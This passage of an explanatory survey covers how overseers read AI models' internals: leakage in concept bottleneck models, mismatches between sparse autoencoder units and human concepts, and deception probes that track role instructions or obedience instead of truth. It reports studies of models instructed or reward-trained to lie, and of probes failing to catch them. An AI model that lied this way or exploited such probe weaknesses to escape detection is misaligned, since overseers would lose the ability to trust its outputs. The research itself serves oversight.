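Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and each μ is the average of h over responses with that label. If the average is (1, 2) for truthful responses and (3, 2) for deceptive ones, w is (2, 0). A new response with activations (2.5, 7) scores 5. If the threshold is 4, halfway between the scores of the two averages, the probe labels the response deceptive.

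### Information that leaks through a bottleneck

The scores in a bottleneck can carry more information than the concepts they stand for. Suppose four bird species are equally common and two have black wings. Knowing whether a bird has black wings narrows four species to two, which is one bit of information. But if the model's scores for "black wings" are always 0.97 and 0.91 for the two black-winged species and 0.08 and 0.03 for the others, the score identifies the species, which is two bits. A person would see four correct answers about wings, even though f could use the decimals to work out the species.

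Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls this *task leakage* and defines it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures shared information, Ĉ is the concept's score, C is the true concept and Y is the answer. In the bird example, the two sides are 2 and 1. A score can also leak information about other concepts. Critics of leakage argue that it makes corrections unreliable, since a radiologist who resets a score may erase whatever else the score carried.

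One way to reduce leakage is to round every score to yes or no before f uses it, a method that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls ad hoc. Another is to train f on the true concepts, so it never learns to use the decimals. When Koh and colleagues did this, their model named the wrong bird 24.0% of the time, versus 19.9% when they trained f and g together. Leakage may explain part of that gap, but training f and g together also slightly lowered the concept error, from 3.4% to 3.1%.

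*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing for leakage by predicting the answer from the concepts least related to it. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the concepts' true values do, the scores must contain extra information. Low measured leakage can still mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.0523 in a standard bottleneck model and only 0.0017 in another design, but the second design predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

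Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales can be accurate only if information about scales reaches f in some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to stay accurate when people supply the correct value of every concept, so that their corrections can still be useful despite the leakage.

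This is a reasonable defence of accuracy, but it is less useful to an overseer who wants to know why the model gave an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its answers, whether it leaks or not. But leakage makes a missing concept harder to notice, because the answers stay good instead of getting worse, and they depend on something that the concept scores don't show.

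Even a bottleneck with no leakage may fail to represent the concepts people had in mind. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a crow counted as black-winged even if its wings were out of view. A network could do well on that concept by recognising crows.

### Whether a unit matches its name

Nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which concepts to find, so its units may divide things up differently than people do. It may split one concept over several units, such as one for stripes and another for bellies. A general unit may also have gaps that narrower units cover, which researchers call *absorption*. For instance, a unit that is active for most words beginning with "s" might be inactive for many beginning with "st" because a different unit responds to those. An overseer who watched only the general unit would miss those "st" words.

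Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared units with labels that people had given to photographs. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 units on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, then tested them in four steps:

1. For each human label, such as "striped belly", they found the unit whose active photographs agreed best with the label.
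2. They set aside the photographs that this unit covered and looked for another unit to cover the rest, up to a total of three.
3. They counted the attribute as present if any of the chosen units was active, and computed an F1 score against the human labels.
4. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, for instance from a solid belly to a striped one, and checked whether the chosen units switched on or off as they should.

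The last step matters because a unit can match a label without detecting the attribute. The four photographs that most strongly activated one unit matched to "sports ball" were all of tennis, but not all of them showed the ball, so the unit may detect tennis scenes. Another unit, matched to birds with orange upperparts, also responded to birds that were orange underneath.

The score for the last step is the average change in the units for the added attribute minus the average change in the units for the removed one. If the edits raise the share of pictures with an active "striped" unit by 0.6 and lower the share with an active "solid" unit by 0.4, the score is 0.6 − (−0.4), or 1.0 out of a possible 2. Klotz and colleagues used 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. The highest possible score for the everyday scenes was 1, because the generator only removed objects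 from them.

A larger autoencoder has more units, so it matches human labels better by chance even before training. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. Larger autoencoders still often matched the labels better after this correction, but they could respond worse to the edits. On birds, TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of units active for each image, matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 units, but their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the response to edits eventually declined in three of the four designs.

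The fourth design, which nests smaller sets of units inside larger ones, was an exception. It responded best to the everyday scenes at 2,048 units, though its scores were lower overall. The declines were also mostly milder with DINOv2 embeddings. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but someone who relies on these units would do better to run the editing test on the autoencoder they are using.

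The rule in the third step works if the concept of a striped belly is split between one unit for sparrows with striped bellies and another for wrens with striped bellies. It works badly if the concept is split between a stripe unit and a belly unit, which is the example Klotz and colleagues give. The concept then requires both units to be active at once, but under the rule a bird with striped wings or a plain belly would also count.

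### Naming a unit and finding a concept's unit

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines units in this second way. It treats a human concept as a set of examples and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it. A group of units stands for the inputs that activate all of them. Researchers can then measure the mismatch between a concept and a unit by counting the examples that the unit misses plus the inputs that it wrongly includes.

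Looking for a unit that matches a concept and looking for a name that fits a unit can give different answers. Suppose a unit is active for all ten pictures of tigers in a collection and all 90 pictures of cars. Someone looking for a unit that covers every tiger will find this one, but someone looking for the best name for the unit will call it "car".

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simulation with overlapping groups of points. They selected units for each concept, then checked which concept described those units best. When the units active for every example of a concept also covered the whole of another concept, a different concept described them best at least 80% of the time. This happened less than 5% of the time for narrower concepts that lay inside another's region. An overseer is therefore most likely to misname the units for broad concepts.

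Adding units cannot always fix the mismatch. In the designs for which Zhang and colleagues prove results, each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. If three items lie on a line at 1, 2 and 3, no single boundary separates 2 from the others, but two units can do it together, one active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. If the concept is 1 and 3 without 2, no combination works, because units that are all active at 1 and 3 are also all active at 2. A broad category with a narrower one cut out of its middle has the same problem.

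They also examined 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using a task with clear answers, which was to identify the first letter of a word or piece of a word. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that was active for at least 70% of the items beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these units closely matched their letter. The unit for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", and the units tended to be active for items with the letter in second place. A rule describing the "b" unit scored 0.93 on held-out examples but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a description can pass an ordinary check and still fit the unit badly.

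In absorption, a unit that takes over part of a general unit's role can also respond to items outside the general unit's category. In one autoencoder, the unit for "s" missed 682 items that begin with "s". Another unit, for fragments containing "st", accounted for 306 of these, but it was also active for "estanding", which begins with "e".

Spelling may be an unusually hard test, since a language model deals mostly with meaning. Some units matched human categories. When most of the items that activated one unit also activated a second, fairly specific unit, the second unit stood for a broader category in 70% of cases. One such category was news media, which included Reuters and CNN. But the units for weekdays mostly fell outside the unit for time, although a person would expect them to fall within it.

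### Probes that follow a correlate of the label

Like an image classifier, a probe can rely on a shortcut feature. This can happen even though researchers choose the probe's concept in advance, which seems to avoid the problem of naming.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a common type of deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers train the probe by presenting the same true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two cases apart from the activations during the statement, excluding the last few tokens, so that it has to detect the intention rather than the truth of the finished sentence.

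In earlier tests, this probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on cases such as concealed insider trading. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the ten datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used, the standard probe averaged only 0.689. On one dataset, where a model was pressured to lie about facts it knew, the probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

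The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes, while the layer and the choice of facts each accounted for less than 3%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Part of that rise must come from choosing the probes after seeing the results, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that matching a probe to a known type of deception does help.

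Researchers also disagree about what a deception probe should detect. Natarajan and colleagues count it as a false alarm when a probe flags fiction or role-play, and *Position* (2026) raises the same complaint about harmless sarcasm and recital. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, want probes to flag some role-play. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist denies the Moon landing, they count the answer as a lie, because the model would answer differently in its default assistant persona and the user receives the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. A probe can't satisfy both definitions, so its developers have to choose one before they can measure its errors.

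Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half from the default assistant and half from 15 roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every false answer came after instructions to play a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same role instructions and retested the probes.

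They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe should rank "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, above "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Role and assistant answers | Same role instructions for both | Truth against rule-following |
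|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four earlier probes in the table usually ranked the obedient falsehood above the disobedient truth, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect obedience. The only earlier probe that did well on this test ranked answers in the wrong order on other tests.

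The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so truth and obedience were no longer aligned. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.976 is better evidence, because none of the training data involved these roles. Other correlates of truth probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role instructions.

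As with other shortcuts, more examples like the training data cannot reveal this kind of error. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite:

| Listener | Secret number | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
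| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the secret and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for detecting the secret and its AUROC for detecting the required answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained a model with rewards until it lied to rivals about a secret every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 at detecting the secret in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the secret was still recoverable. Someone who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

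The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also stated the secret, so the probe may have just detected a copy of it. But another result shows that ordinary validation can guarantee little. Two probes for a different model were both perfect on new conversations with allies, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

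The remedy is to train and test on cases where either the concept or a correlate is present without the other. Researchers can build such cases only for correlates they have thought of, and the Gemma 4 result suggests that von Klinski and colleagues have not yet thought of them all.

### Concept frustration

Even when a model represents each human concept accurately, it may relate those concepts in ways people don't expect. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Concept frustration* with a person who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving closer to one pole always means moving away from the other. On a round Earth, though, someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. A model that predicts locations accurately would have to account for depth, and its use of the two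 distances would look inconsistent to anyone who lacked that concept.

To look for such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare two known concepts, r and l, with a unit j from a sparse autoencoder. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj)

where Z is the similarity between the known concepts and S is the similarity of each to the unit. Suppose the similarity of the two distances is −0.6, and their similarities to a unit for depth are −0.5 and −0.7. The product is +0.35. Judging by depth, the two distances should rise and fall together, but their own similarity has the opposite sign, so the three are frustrated, with a strength of 0.35.

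The similarity measure gives more weight than a plain cosine to directions in which a small change would alter the answer to the task. The weights are estimated from a separate network, using inputs for which its answer is uncertain. In 50 simulations of each world, the weighted measure showed more frustration on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005), while plain cosines showed no clear difference (p = 0.12). The researchers had tried five definitions of "uncertain" and kept the one that gave the strongest result, though the other four gave results in the same direction.

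In another 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when a hidden concept frustrated the known ones than when it reinforced them. They also predicted the known concepts less well. An ordinary network did about equally well in both cases, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment and the missing concept was intensity. The second was telling gulls from terns, where the missing concept was wing pattern. In both, training the bottleneck model on the missing concept reduced the measured frustration between the two known concepts.

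This evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and it came from ten overlapping splits of a single dataset. The researchers also knew the missing concept beforehand. An overseer would have only a unit that the measure had singled out and would still need to work out what it stood for, which raises the difficulties that Zhang and colleagues describe. Frustration also does not always mean that a person's concepts are wrong. For example, few people would be puzzled that a furious headline and a joyful one are both intense.

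### Changing the model or teaching the overseer

Developers can try to close the gap by making models use human concepts. Concept bottlenecks do this directly, and AligNet does it more loosely by moving a network's similarities towards people's. This lets overseers act on what they read without learning anything new. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected some of a model's mistaken concepts, the model's accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models also needed far fewer training examples to match the ordinary network's accuracy.

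The main drawback is that someone has to identify and label the right concepts in advance. If the list is incomplete, the model either loses accuracy or lets information leak. The X-ray task suited this approach because radiologists already use the same concepts to assign the grade, but there is no comparable checklist for deception.

The alternative is to teach people the model's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines have concepts for which people have no words, and propose coining new words for them. Schut and colleagues tried teaching by example. They extracted concepts from the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and showed positions illustrating those concepts to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than before, though four people are too few to show how well this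 would work for others.

At its best, this approach gives people new distinctions without changing the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found some possible examples in Gemma-2-2B. The words that activated both a unit for forms of "add" and a unit for verbs about sorting formed a sensible group of their own, including "add", "insert" and "delete". Other units were often active together too, but the researchers could identify no meaning in their combinations.

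The main drawback is the effort of learning, since a model may have thousands of units and people need many examples to learn each concept. They can also learn the wrong concept from those examples. Someone who studied the "b" unit might decide that it detects words beginning with "b", answer most test questions correctly and still be surprised by "listBox". To prevent this, a teacher would have to include examples that fit the model's concept but not the nearest human one, or the reverse, as the researchers did for their probes.
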